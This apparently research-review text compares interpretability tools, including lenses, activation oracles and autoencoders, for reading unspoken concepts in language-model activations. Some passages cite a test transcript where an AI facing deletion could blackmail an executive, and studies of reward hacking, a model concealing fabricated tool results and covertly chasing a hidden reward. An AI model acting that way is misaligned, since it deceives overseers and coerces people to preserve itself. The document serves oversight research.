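Instructions that name the target concept can prime the model, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a question can change the readout without naming the concept. They put one of two questions before the same short passage, since text that comes later can't alter the activations at earlier tokens. One question asked for the next word, which requires the model to use some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. They counted the positions in the passage at which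 the property's name reached the lens's top ten.

When asked for the next word of a passage that led up to an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions. The pattern was the same for a passage that called for the past tense and for four others that depended on dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. In the dialect example, the model correctly continued a British-spelled passage with "colour".

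The next word fitted the property every time, so the model was using the property whether or not its name was readable. These six examples don't establish a rate, however, and some priming may remain, because a question about parts of speech could bring up grammatical terms in general. Checking whether "noun" and "verb" rose as much as "adjective" would show whether the lens had picked up the model's judgement.

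A larger experiment used line widths again, with eleven passages and three tasks. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Positions where the lens showed numbers | Normal answer | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text at the same line width | 0 | Line break near the right column | No change |
| State the width | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | More than 20 | F | S |

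The swap was slightly inexact, since 46 should have become 66. But the pattern held across the eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The model needs some record of the width to break the line in the right place, but there was no evidence that this record was in a form that the lens could read or the swap could change.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache interpret the line-width and adjective results as the same information moving from automatic use to a form the model can access on demand. Both helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the experiments, and they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress. Their commentary is an informed interpretation, but it adds no measurements of Claude.

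### When a lens and a probe disagree

Behaviour is indirect evidence that a property is in the activations. In a companion experiment, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the property with a linear probe. They used 24 stimuli for each of four categories: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. For instance, they might give the model a JavaScript function and tell it to imagine that the function was written in Python. For comparison, they also gave it real Python.

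To build the probe, they subtracted the average activation on texts without the property from the average on texts with it. From this direction $w$ they removed $w_J$, the part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce, and scored each activation $h$ along what was left:

$$w=\mu_{\text{with}}-\mu_{\text{without}},\qquad \text{score}=(w-w_J)\cdot h.$$

The results, measured in standard deviations from a baseline without the instruction, were:

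| What the model reads | Property's name in the lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original text with an instruction to imagine the property | Typically up by several | Within about 1 of the baseline |
| Text that really has the property | Up in some categories, barely present in others | Up by 3 to 6 |

So the instruction made "python" appear in the lens's output without making the model encode the JavaScript as Python. Conversely, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

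The probe's steady output is less surprising than it looks. The researchers had removed everything that the lens vectors could express, so the probe could not respond to the content that the instruction was most likely to add. They had also fitted the probe to real texts, and one fitted to imagined Python might have found a change elsewhere in the activations. The test is good evidence that imagining a property doesn't change how the model encodes the text, but weaker evidence that instructions change only what the lens vectors can express.

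### What a miss means

Rank scoring counts the past-tense sentence as a miss, since the model had the information and the lens didn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues would say that the lens was right. On their account, the model keeps some information in a form used for routine text prediction, and puts it into a separate, readable form only when it has to report it or reason with it. If they are right, a benchmark that counts every miss as the tool's fault would penalise a lens for correctly showing that "past" was not in the readable form.

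The lens may instead be incomplete. Nanda calls the averaged Jacobian a crude method that will miss some concepts, and doesn't consider it a canonical way to read the model's working memory. The model could have represented "past" along a direction that the lens doesn't cover, and the concept could still have been available for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens captures this memory only partially. In some of the layers where the memory first becomes readable, the next MLP amplified certain sparse-autoencoder features even more strongly than it amplified the lens's own vectors. They take this as a sign that those features are closer to the model's actual working memory.

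Their account also risks becoming unfalsifiable. If "accessible to the model" just means "visible in the J-lens", no miss could be evidence against the lens. Accessibility needs a separate test, such as whether the model can report the content or use it in a new task.

The paired questions show that the lens must have a usable vector for "adjective", because the word appears when the question asks for it. Its absence under the next-word question therefore can't be due to a gap in the lens's vocabulary. But the model might still have held the same content in another form and been able to report it.

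Intervening on the part of the activation that the lens leaves out can test this. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. As with the two-step prompts, they split an averaged activation for each item into a lens part, which held about 6 to 7% of the variance here, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping in a new item's lens part put that item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%, and on none when the researchers held the item's lens components at their original values. For items like these, the model's answer seems to come from the part of the activation that the lens captures.

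The same test would be more informative for tense, where the lens and the probe disagreed. A researcher could shift the activations along the tense probe, hold the lens components for "past" and "present" fixed, and ask the model when the events took place. If the answer changed, the model's report would depend on something the lens had missed. If only the tense of its continuation changed, that would support the claim that the lens correctly omitted "past".

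An easier precaution is to pair every benchmark prompt with one that asks for the concept directly. The boot prompt's partner would ask which country the description fits before giving the description. If the model answers "Italy" but the lens doesn't show "Italy" at any position in either prompt, the lens is probably at fault. If the lens shows "Italy" only in the second prompt, the model may have found the currency in the first without using a readable "Italy". The miss shouldn't count against the lens until an intervention has tested that possibility.

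## When the unspoken step is longer than one token

A lens can also miss a concept because the model's vocabulary has no single token for it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a transcript in which an AI system facing deletion could blackmail an executive over an affair. The lens's top entries were "black" and "ext", which is presumably the start of "extortion". On a multihop prompt whose intermediate concept was "photosynthesis", the closest token it returned was "phot".

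All three lenses have this limit because they end with the unembedding, which has one row per token. There is a row for "black" but none for "blackmail". Taking a derivative for the whole word isn't straightforward either. The probability that the model writes "blackmail" after a text $x$ is

$$P(\text{blackmail}\mid x)=P(\text{black}\mid x)\;P(\text{mail}\mid x,\text{black}).$$

The last factor describes what the model does after it has written "black", so a researcher would have to add "black" to the text before differentiating, and do the same for every other long word.

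As a result, one vector for "black" has to represent the colour, black holes, blackberries and blackmail. Even a single-token word can be too vague. An auditing agent that used the J-lens did poorly at finding reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that "reward" on its own may be too ambiguous to reveal this behaviour.

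### Four ways to score "blackmail"

If a benchmark includes concepts longer than one token, it needs a rule for deciding when a lens has found one. Suppose a vocabulary splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail", and an item needs a score of at least 7 to reach the top ten. The table applies four rules to invented scores for four passages. Only the first passage is about blackmail.

| Passage | "black" | "mail" | Credit the first token | Credit any token | Average the tokens | Rank whole words |
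|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blackmail plot | 9 | 3 | Found | Found | Missed (6) | Found |
| Clothes for a funeral | 9 | 2 | False alarm | False alarm | Absent (5.5) | Absent |
| A post office | 2 | 9 | Absent | False alarm | Absent (5.5) | Absent |
| A black letterbox | 8 | 8 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm (8) | Absent |

If the lens gets credit for a word's first token, "black" counts as detecting "blackmail" both when the model is reasoning about a blackmail plot and when it is only reasoning about funeral clothes. A benchmark where every prompt has a concept to find doesn't measure these false alarms, so the rule makes the lens look more precise than it is. The size of the problem depends on how many words share the first token. "Phot" narrows the options considerably, whereas "un" would barely narrow them.

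Counting a match on any of a word's tokens is even more lenient, and it favours long words. A four-token word has four chances to reach the top ten, so a lens could appear to improve as words get longer.

Averaging fails in the opposite direction. "Mail" is unlikely until "black" has been written, so its low score lowers the average for the real "blackmail" case, while the black letterbox passes easily. Gong and colleagues point out that averaging also ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

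Ranking whole words avoids all of the errors in the table, provided that the list contains "blackmail" and has a good vector for it. If the word is missing from the list, the lens might show "threat" or "extortion" instead, and the benchmark would record a miss.

Gong and colleagues tested some of these options against a known answer. They chose 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their open models, so each word has its own J-lens vector. They then split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", built a vector from the pieces, and checked whether the nearest of the 500 original vectors belonged to the word they had split.

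| Vector built from | Right word nearest, across five models |
|---|---|
| First piece | 29.0–58.2% |
| Average of both pieces | 23.4–66.8% |
| Activations after the model has read both pieces | 98.0–99.8% |

Averaging the pieces' vectors beat using only the first piece's vector on four of the models, but never by much more than ten percentage points. The pieces' vectors are evidently a poor substitute for the word's vector, even though the model easily combines the pieces when they appear in its input.

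A harder test used 37 pairs of concepts that start with the same token, so the first-token rule can't separate them. A rule passed on a pair if it scored the right concept higher on both prompts. On the three smaller models, averaging passed on 7 to 18 pairs and vectors for the whole concept passed on 19 to 26. Whole-concept vectors are clearly better, but they still failed on roughly a third to a half of the pairs.

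### Whether models treat split words as units

Giving "blackmail" its own vector makes sense only if the model represents the word as a unit somewhere. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models do this when they copy text. Their prompts contained a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later repeated the text that led up to it. They took the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) at the point just before the word would reappear, and inserted it into a prompt without the word. Some heads made "ax" more likely as the token after "w". Because these heads promoted the second piece before the model had written the first, they were probably carrying the whole word.

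The largest effect was at least three times smaller when random tokens replaced a real word, so these heads don't simply carry whatever comes next. They attend to the last token of the earlier word, when the model has processed the whole word. Disabling them in Llama-2-7B made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy token by token impaired the copying of nonsense but not the other two tasks, and the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. The pattern was similar in two other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

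This is good evidence for words that appear in the prompt, where the model can assemble a word at its last token. An unspoken word like "photosynthesis" has no last token in the prompt, so a benchmark has to show separately that the model represents the whole concept and uses it.

### How the template lens works

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to give words longer than one token their own vectors. For each word $w$ in a list of about 12,700 common words, they asked Claude to write short passages that led up to $w$ and stopped just before it, without using $w$. They also asked Claude to vary the topic, framing and style. A passage for "photosynthesis" might end with "Plants make sugar from sunlight through".

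The researchers ran the model under study on the passages and averaged its activations at the final position, which gave one average $\mu_w(\ell)$ for each word and layer. The template for the word is

$$t_w(\ell)=(\Sigma_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell)-\mu(\ell)\big).$$

Here $\mu(\ell)$ is the mean activation over all the passages, $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary around that mean, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting the mean removes what the passages share, such as being unfinished English sentences.

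Multiplying by the inverse covariance, known as whitening, gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. Suppose a word's average lies 2 units from the mean in a direction with a variance of 4, and 1 unit away in an uncorrelated direction with a variance of 0.25. Whitening turns these shifts into $2/4=0.5$ and $1/0.25=4$. The smaller shift counts for more because ordinary variation seldom produces it.

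The formula contains no derivatives, but under ideal conditions it points in nearly the same direction as the J-lens. The reason is Stein's lemma, which says that for a Gaussian variable $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

Let $x$ be the activation and $g(x)$ the probability that the model continues with $w$. The left side is then the average effect of a small nudge on that probability, which is approximately what the J-lens computes for a single-token word. On the right side, weighting activations by the probability of $w$ picks out the ones that come before $w$:

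$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]=P(w)\,(\mu_w-\mu).$$

So, apart from the small $\lambda$ term, the right side is the template multiplied by the word's frequency, which changes the vector's length but not its direction.

The conditions hold only loosely. Activations aren't Gaussian, and the probability of $w$ also depends on activations at other positions. The J-lens differentiates the final residual stream rather than the output probabilities. It also includes effects on later positions, while a template uses only the position just before the word. Stein's lemma explains why the two lenses might resemble each other, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

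A template can be used like any other lens vector. On the transcript about the executive, the template lens showed "blackmail", and on the photosynthesis prompt it put the full word at or near the top. Templates also worked in a coordinate swap. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, it answered "German", and the reverse swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change.

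### Results by length

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. They tested readouts on 126 prompts and swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token concepts and 59 with longer ones. A readout succeeded if the concept ranked in the top ten.

| Test | J-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|
| Readout, one token | Good | Slightly worse than the J-lens |
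| Readout, longer concepts | Falls sharply with length | Roughly constant |
| Swap, one token | Works | Modestly better than the J-lens |
| Swap, longer concepts | Drops significantly | No such drop |

The small differences on single-token concepts mean little, because the samples are too small to measure them reliably. If a swap succeeds on 70% of 53 pairs, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 81%. The differences were also reversed on an earlier set of 50 prompts, all with single-token concepts, where the template lens was modestly ahead on readouts and behind on swaps.

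The decline with length is more convincing, partly because the template lens serves as a control. It found the concepts with longer names on the same prompts, so the information was there. Without this control, the J-lens's decline could have meant that the model was worse at identifying rare concepts, since longer words tend to be rarer.

Gurnee and colleagues don't say exactly when a lens that ranks single tokens counts as having found a four-token word. They say that averaging the tokens' scores didn't help, which suggests that their main rule was to look for the first token. If so, their result seems to conflict with the later study by Gong and colleagues, who found that first tokens stayed readable in the J-lens for concepts of two to four tokens. The models and prompts differ, so both findings may be right, but the size of the J-lens's decline could still depend heavily on the scoring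 rule.

The swap results avoid this ambiguity because success is measured by the model's answer, but a version of the France and Paris objection applies to them. Passages that lead up to "Beethoven" probably mention Germany or Vienna more often than other passages, so the template may partly encode "German" as well. A swap could then push the model towards "German" without the model looking up Beethoven's nationality. Comparing the depths at which concept swaps and answer swaps take effect, as the researchers did for J-lens vectors, would help to rule this out.

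### Where the template lens goes wrong

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept. Gurnee and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods fit a linear predictor of the model's output. On the boot prompt, a template for "euro" would respond to any early sign that the text will name a European currency, whether or not the model had reached that answer. Scores based on the best rank in any layer would partly hide this fault, because "Italy" could still enter the top ten in some layer.

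A small set of words also appeared near the top on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. These words take up places that relevant words could have filled, and if one of them were a known concept, the lens would get credit without having detected it. The researchers deleted them from the list, which worked well, though they admit it isn't a principled solution. In a benchmark, the deletions should come before anyone sees the scores.

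The final layer provides a separate check, because only the choice of the next token remains, so a lens should show the model's next word. The researchers took transcripts where that word was on the template list and found it in the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. Applying the model's final rescaling step first helped somewhat. The low rate suggests that many templates are imprecise, though poor next-token prediction would matter less in the middle layers.

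Some of this may depend on how the lens computes its scores. Gurnee and colleagues project the activation onto each template, so words with longer vectors can get more extreme scores. The public template lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, instead uses the cosine between the activation and the template, which ignores length. This might reduce the number of recurring words, and scoring the same templates both ways would be an easy test.

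### Top ten out of how many?

A word is more likely to reach the top ten by chance in a shorter list. In a randomly ordered list of 12,700 words, a given word has a $10/12{,}700$ chance of being in the top ten, or about 0.08%. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an illustrative size, the chance is $10/150{,}000$, or about 0.007%. Taking the best rank across many layers raises both probabilities, as it did for the useless lens with GPT-2's vocabulary.

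| Independent chances | 12,700 words | 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| 50 layers | 3.9% | 0.33% |
| 50 layers at 20 positions | 54% | 6.4% |

Real layers and positions are far from independent, so the bottom row is an overestimate. But a benchmark that searches a whole passage with a short list could still award many points for chance matches.

When the benchmark reads one position, chance adds only a few points. Competition between similar items probably matters more. A token vocabulary may contain "Italy", "Italian", "Italia" and 意大利, along with fragments and capitalised forms, and these can push one another down the ranking. A list of common English words has far fewer near-duplicates, so "Italy" might rank 25th among tokens and 6th among words in the same activation. A rough correction is to compare equal shares of the two lists, which would match the top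 ten of 12,700 words with the top 118 of 150,000 tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the list in their photosynthesis example only as "a large ranking universe". They don't give its size or say whether both lenses ranked the same items in the length test. If the template lens ranked only its own 12,700 words, its readouts had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its vectors. That would make the two lenses' scores hard to compare, but it wouldn't explain why the J-lens scores lower on longer words, because each lens presumably used the same list at every length.

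Gong and colleagues solve the problem by ranking whole concepts and the full token vocabulary together in a single list. The right concept is always among the candidates. If the list were in random order, that concept would appear in the top ten at some layer for 0.14% to 0.33% of prompts, depending on the model. Their lenses scored so far above these rates that the effect of chance is negligible.

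### Completing the fragment instead of listing every word

Gong and colleagues published their own method, Concept Lens, in August 2026. It needs no fixed list, because it uses a fragment such as "black" as a clue and has the model complete it. In one of their prompts, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth.

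Concept Lens gives the model the prompt again, together with high-ranking tokens such as "black", and collects the phrases the model makes from them. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by a sentence stating that the capital of France is Paris. The sentence about France never changes, so differences in its activations must come from the phrase. The method averages these differences over several positions to get a vector for the phrase, then compares this vector with the activation from the original prompt.

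The researchers tested it on 2,400 prompts with concepts of two to four tokens. They also tested a template lens that they rebuilt with 38,400 entries. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the concept reached the top ten. For the last two columns, the researchers added the right concept to the candidates if it was missing.

| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens (J-lens) | Template lens, concept supplied | Concept Lens (J-lens), concept supplied |
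|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9 | 44.3 | 67.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2 | 37.4 | 69.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 31.5 | 73.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21.9 | 23.1 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5 | 46.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

The R-lens, the proposed successor to the J-lens, raised Concept Lens's average from 36.6% to 54.5% when Concept Lens had to find the concepts itself.

Most of the template lens's failures came from missing words. Its list contained only 25.7% of the known concepts, and no vector can find a concept that isn't listed:

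$$\text{share found}=\text{share on the list}\times\text{share of listed concepts found}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is $25.7\%\times77.4\%=19.9\%$. A list of 12,800 entries, close to the original size, would have covered 10.8%. The benchmark is a severe test of coverage because 63% of its concepts are phrases of two or more words and many are people's names. Still, an investigator who doesn't know which concepts a model is using can't choose a list to suit them.

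The last two columns don't compare the methods on equal terms. Each concept in the template lens competed with tens of thousands of other listed words, whereas each concept in Concept Lens competed only with the phrases proposed for that prompt. Concepts in both lenses also competed with the whole token vocabulary, which limits the difference.

A more basic worry about Concept Lens is that the model reads the prompt when it proposes phrases, so it could work out "black hole" then even if the original activation didn't contain that concept. Without any clue from a lens, the models proposed the right concept on 43% to 71% of prompts. Qwen 3.6 27B did better without the R-lens's clues (61.7%) than with them (43.0%). A proposed phrase is therefore no evidence about the activation, and any evidence must come from the comparison that follows.

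To test the comparison, the researchers kept the candidates fixed and swapped the activations of two prompts with different concepts. The share of right concepts that ranked in the top ten fell from 60–87% to 1–10%, so the ranking depends on the activation. But the two prompts also differ in their descriptions. An activation that held only "strong gravity" and "trapped light" might lie closer to "black hole" than to the other prompt's concept, and so pass the same test.

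Interventions provide better evidence that the model uses the concept. Replacing one concept's vector with another's brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with at most 1.6% for random vectors. With templates, the rate was only 1% to 10%. Templates had worked on Claude, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Gong and colleagues used different models and a different kind of replacement, and their templates may also have been worse.

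Concept Lens is quicker and cheaper to prepare for a new model. On Qwen 3.6 27B, preparation took at most six minutes on an A100 graphics processor, assuming a J-lens already existed. The template lens took 20 to 30 hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for generating passages. Once prepared, the template lens is faster to use, taking about half a second per prompt compared with more than four seconds for Concept Lens.

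### What the tokeniser decides

The same concept can be one token in one model and several in another. In Gong and colleagues' benchmark, 81% of concepts take two tokens and 4% take four in Gemma-3, compared with 72% and 7% in Llama-3.1. A result for "two-token concepts" therefore covers somewhat different concepts in each model. Comparing models on the same concepts, regardless of token count, avoids this mismatch.

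Numbers are harder to handle. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits, although a model working with twenty-two probably has a direction for that number as a whole. In such a model, the intermediate results of "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" become "2", "1" and "4", "2", and all of these digits already appear in the prompt. Counting any of them as a success would break the rule that the concept must be absent from the prompt. Even a "2" that does reflect the model's intermediate result could stand for 2, 21 or 200. A score on the order-of-operations set therefore means little for these models unless the researchers say which forms of each number they accepted. Accepting only words such as "forty" would be safer, but it would miss any number that the model represents without a matching word.

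Some vocabularies also let a lens express more in a single token. Chinese tokens often carry more meaning than English ones, and in Qwen 3.6 27B one token can be a whole phrase, such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean"). Nanda's team saw this token and three similar ones on ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. After a line about a drummer boy, they appeared at the line break, shortly before "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or a rhyme, but ablating the vectors had little effect. The results are preliminary because the team chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent.

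Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing, but that a single-token lens can't show it. If so, a benchmark using the J-lens could detect an intermediate step in Qwen but miss the same step in another model. Researchers can use the public template lens for Qwen to look for such content in English, since its 13,731 entries include "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means". Building the same list for a model without the Chinese tokens would test Nanda's suspicion directly.

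## Scoring tools that answer in free text

The template lens and Concept Lens can show whole phrases, but both rank them in a list. Three other reading tools have a language model write about an activation in phrases or sentences. Their output can include words of any length, and it can describe who might blackmail whom, whereas a lens shows "black" and "affair" as separate entries.

The cost is the simple rank score. A written answer has no ranks, so somebody must decide whether "a Mediterranean country" counts as "Italy".

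### How the three tools produce text

An Activation Oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

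$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The remaining layers process the result along with the words of the question. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about instructions the model had received, others ask yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment, and the rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

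A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study from Anthropic, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

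$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on summaries written by Claude typically brought the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The oracle lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, builds on their template lens. They train a reconstructor $R$ to turn any phrase into a template vector, then freeze it. A second model learns by reinforcement learning to propose phrases $p_k$ whose vectors together rebuild the activation:

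$$h\approx\sum_k c_k\,R(p_k),\qquad c_k\ge 0.$$

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the whitened activation variance on average. On the transcript about the executive, where the J-lens showed "black", the phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". Just before the return statement of a buggy function, they included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. Continuations sampled from the model at that point contained only the next line of code, so the tool was not simply predicting the text. These are selected examples, and on two of the nine prompts shown, the researchers picked the best of five reconstructions, so the examples don't give a success rate on known concepts.

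### Five problems for a grader

Suppose a tool reads the activation at "boot" in the prompt about the boot-shaped country's currency. Each of these invented answers would cause a different difficulty:

| Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "The model is recalling a fact to finish a sentence" | Fits almost any factual prompt |
| "The model is thinking of a treaty signed in Rome in 1957" | Adds detail that the prompt doesn't support |
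| "The text describes a country shaped like a boot" | Repeats the prompt |
| "Italy" | May come from the tool's own knowledge |
| "A republic on the Mediterranean" | May or may not count as Italy |

Vague answers are a common failure. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 and found that their answers were often too vague to falsify. A grader who checks only whether an answer is consistent with the known concept will accept vague answers. One remedy is to check each answer against other prompts, and give no credit if it fits the spider prompt as well as the boot prompt.

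When pushed to be specific, the oracles confidently invented details. NLAs also invent details: given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. To see how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the passage. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

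Those results cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked the same way, and they could be either more or less reliable than claims about the text.

Text inversion is harder to spot because the answer is true. The activation at "boot" carries information about the preceding words, and much of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby tokens, so the oracle may reconstruct the prompt and base its answer on that text. The oracle is itself a capable language model, so if it recovers "the country shaped like a boot", it can use its own knowledge to work out "Italy", whether or not the original model had done so.

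This makes some tests that are strict for a lens much more lenient for a free-text tool. In the copying task, "seven" in the J-lens was good evidence that Claude had silently evaluated 3² − 2, because a fixed matrix has little capacity to do the arithmetic itself. An oracle, however, could recover "3² − 2" from the activations and do the calculation itself.

Paraphrases bring the grader's judgement into the score. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on models with a secret word. Their exact-match rule looks for the word anywhere in the answer, so "leafy" counts for "leaf" but "foliage" doesn't. By the same rule, "microwave" would count for "wave". They therefore also had Claude Sonnet rate each answer from 0 to 3:

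| Rating | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | The word itself or an inflected form |
| 2 | A close neighbour or a good clue |
| 1 | Only the broad category |
| 0 | Something unrelated, or a refusal |

The scoring rule can change a result considerably. One group of oracles recovered the secret word 35% of the time when only exact matches counted, and 51% when closely associated words also counted.

Language-model judges are more reliable on some questions than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had one decide whether NLA descriptions mentioned being in a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a judge for a less clear-cut question. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which Qwen made up a result without admitting it. The judge then looked for signs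 in the NLA descriptions that Qwen knew the result was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". Results varied so much between training seeds that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Reconstructing an activation from its description is a way to score the description without a judge. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses the accuracy of the reconstruction as a proxy for the accuracy of the description, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Information can identify something without describing it, as a passport number does for its holder.

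False sentences can also raise the FVE. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned King Jungjong whenever a passage concerned Korean court records. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it could learn to turn the king's name into an activation typical of such passages. The FVE would then rise even though most of the passages never mentioned him.

Some early evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models. The descriptions these models produced identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about ten bits of information ($\log_2 1000\approx 10$), so ten independent yes-or-no facts about topic and grammar would be enough, even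 if none of them concerned an intermediate step.

A good reconstruction can also miss the intermediate step. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and "Italy" may be in that 30%.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges the faithfulness of each claim in a description instead of giving the whole description a single score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this with the reconstructor, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. But false claims related to the passage helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, and the results were too noisy to verify any one claim.

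They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This test doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because translating a false claim about King Jungjong into French would also preserve its meaning.

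Interventions give better evidence. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

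Since the edit contained "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than a random vector. However, the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

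The oracle lens's reconstructor is frozen before the phrase-writing model trains, so the two models can't adapt to each other's false claims. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this makes made-up claims less likely than in an NLA. The oracle lens's 31% is lower than an NLA's FVE, but the two figures use different measures of variance, and neither measures what share of the phrases is true.

### AObench

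Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, released AObench, a set of eleven tasks designed to resist text inversion while measuring vagueness and invention. How well each task resists text inversion depends on where its known answer comes from:

| Task | Known answer or standard | Could recovered text be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens after different contexts | The answers should differ | Yes, if the tool recovers the earlier context |
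| Secret word | A word the model learned to hide | Only if the text gives hints |
| Persona | Facts about an assigned persona | Depends on where the facts are |
| Interrupted exam question | The model's answer if forced to stop reasoning | Partly, by solving the question |
| Backtracking | Whether the model is about to revise its reasoning | Partly, if the text shows doubt |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model is flattering the user's view | Partly |
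| Missing information | A gap in the question that the model overlooks | Partly, by spotting the gap |
| Hidden number | Numbers in an equation | Probably |
| Problem domain | The subject of the text | Yes |
| Not obviously wrong | Consistency with the context | Yes |
| Specificity | A concrete, falsifiable answer | Yes |

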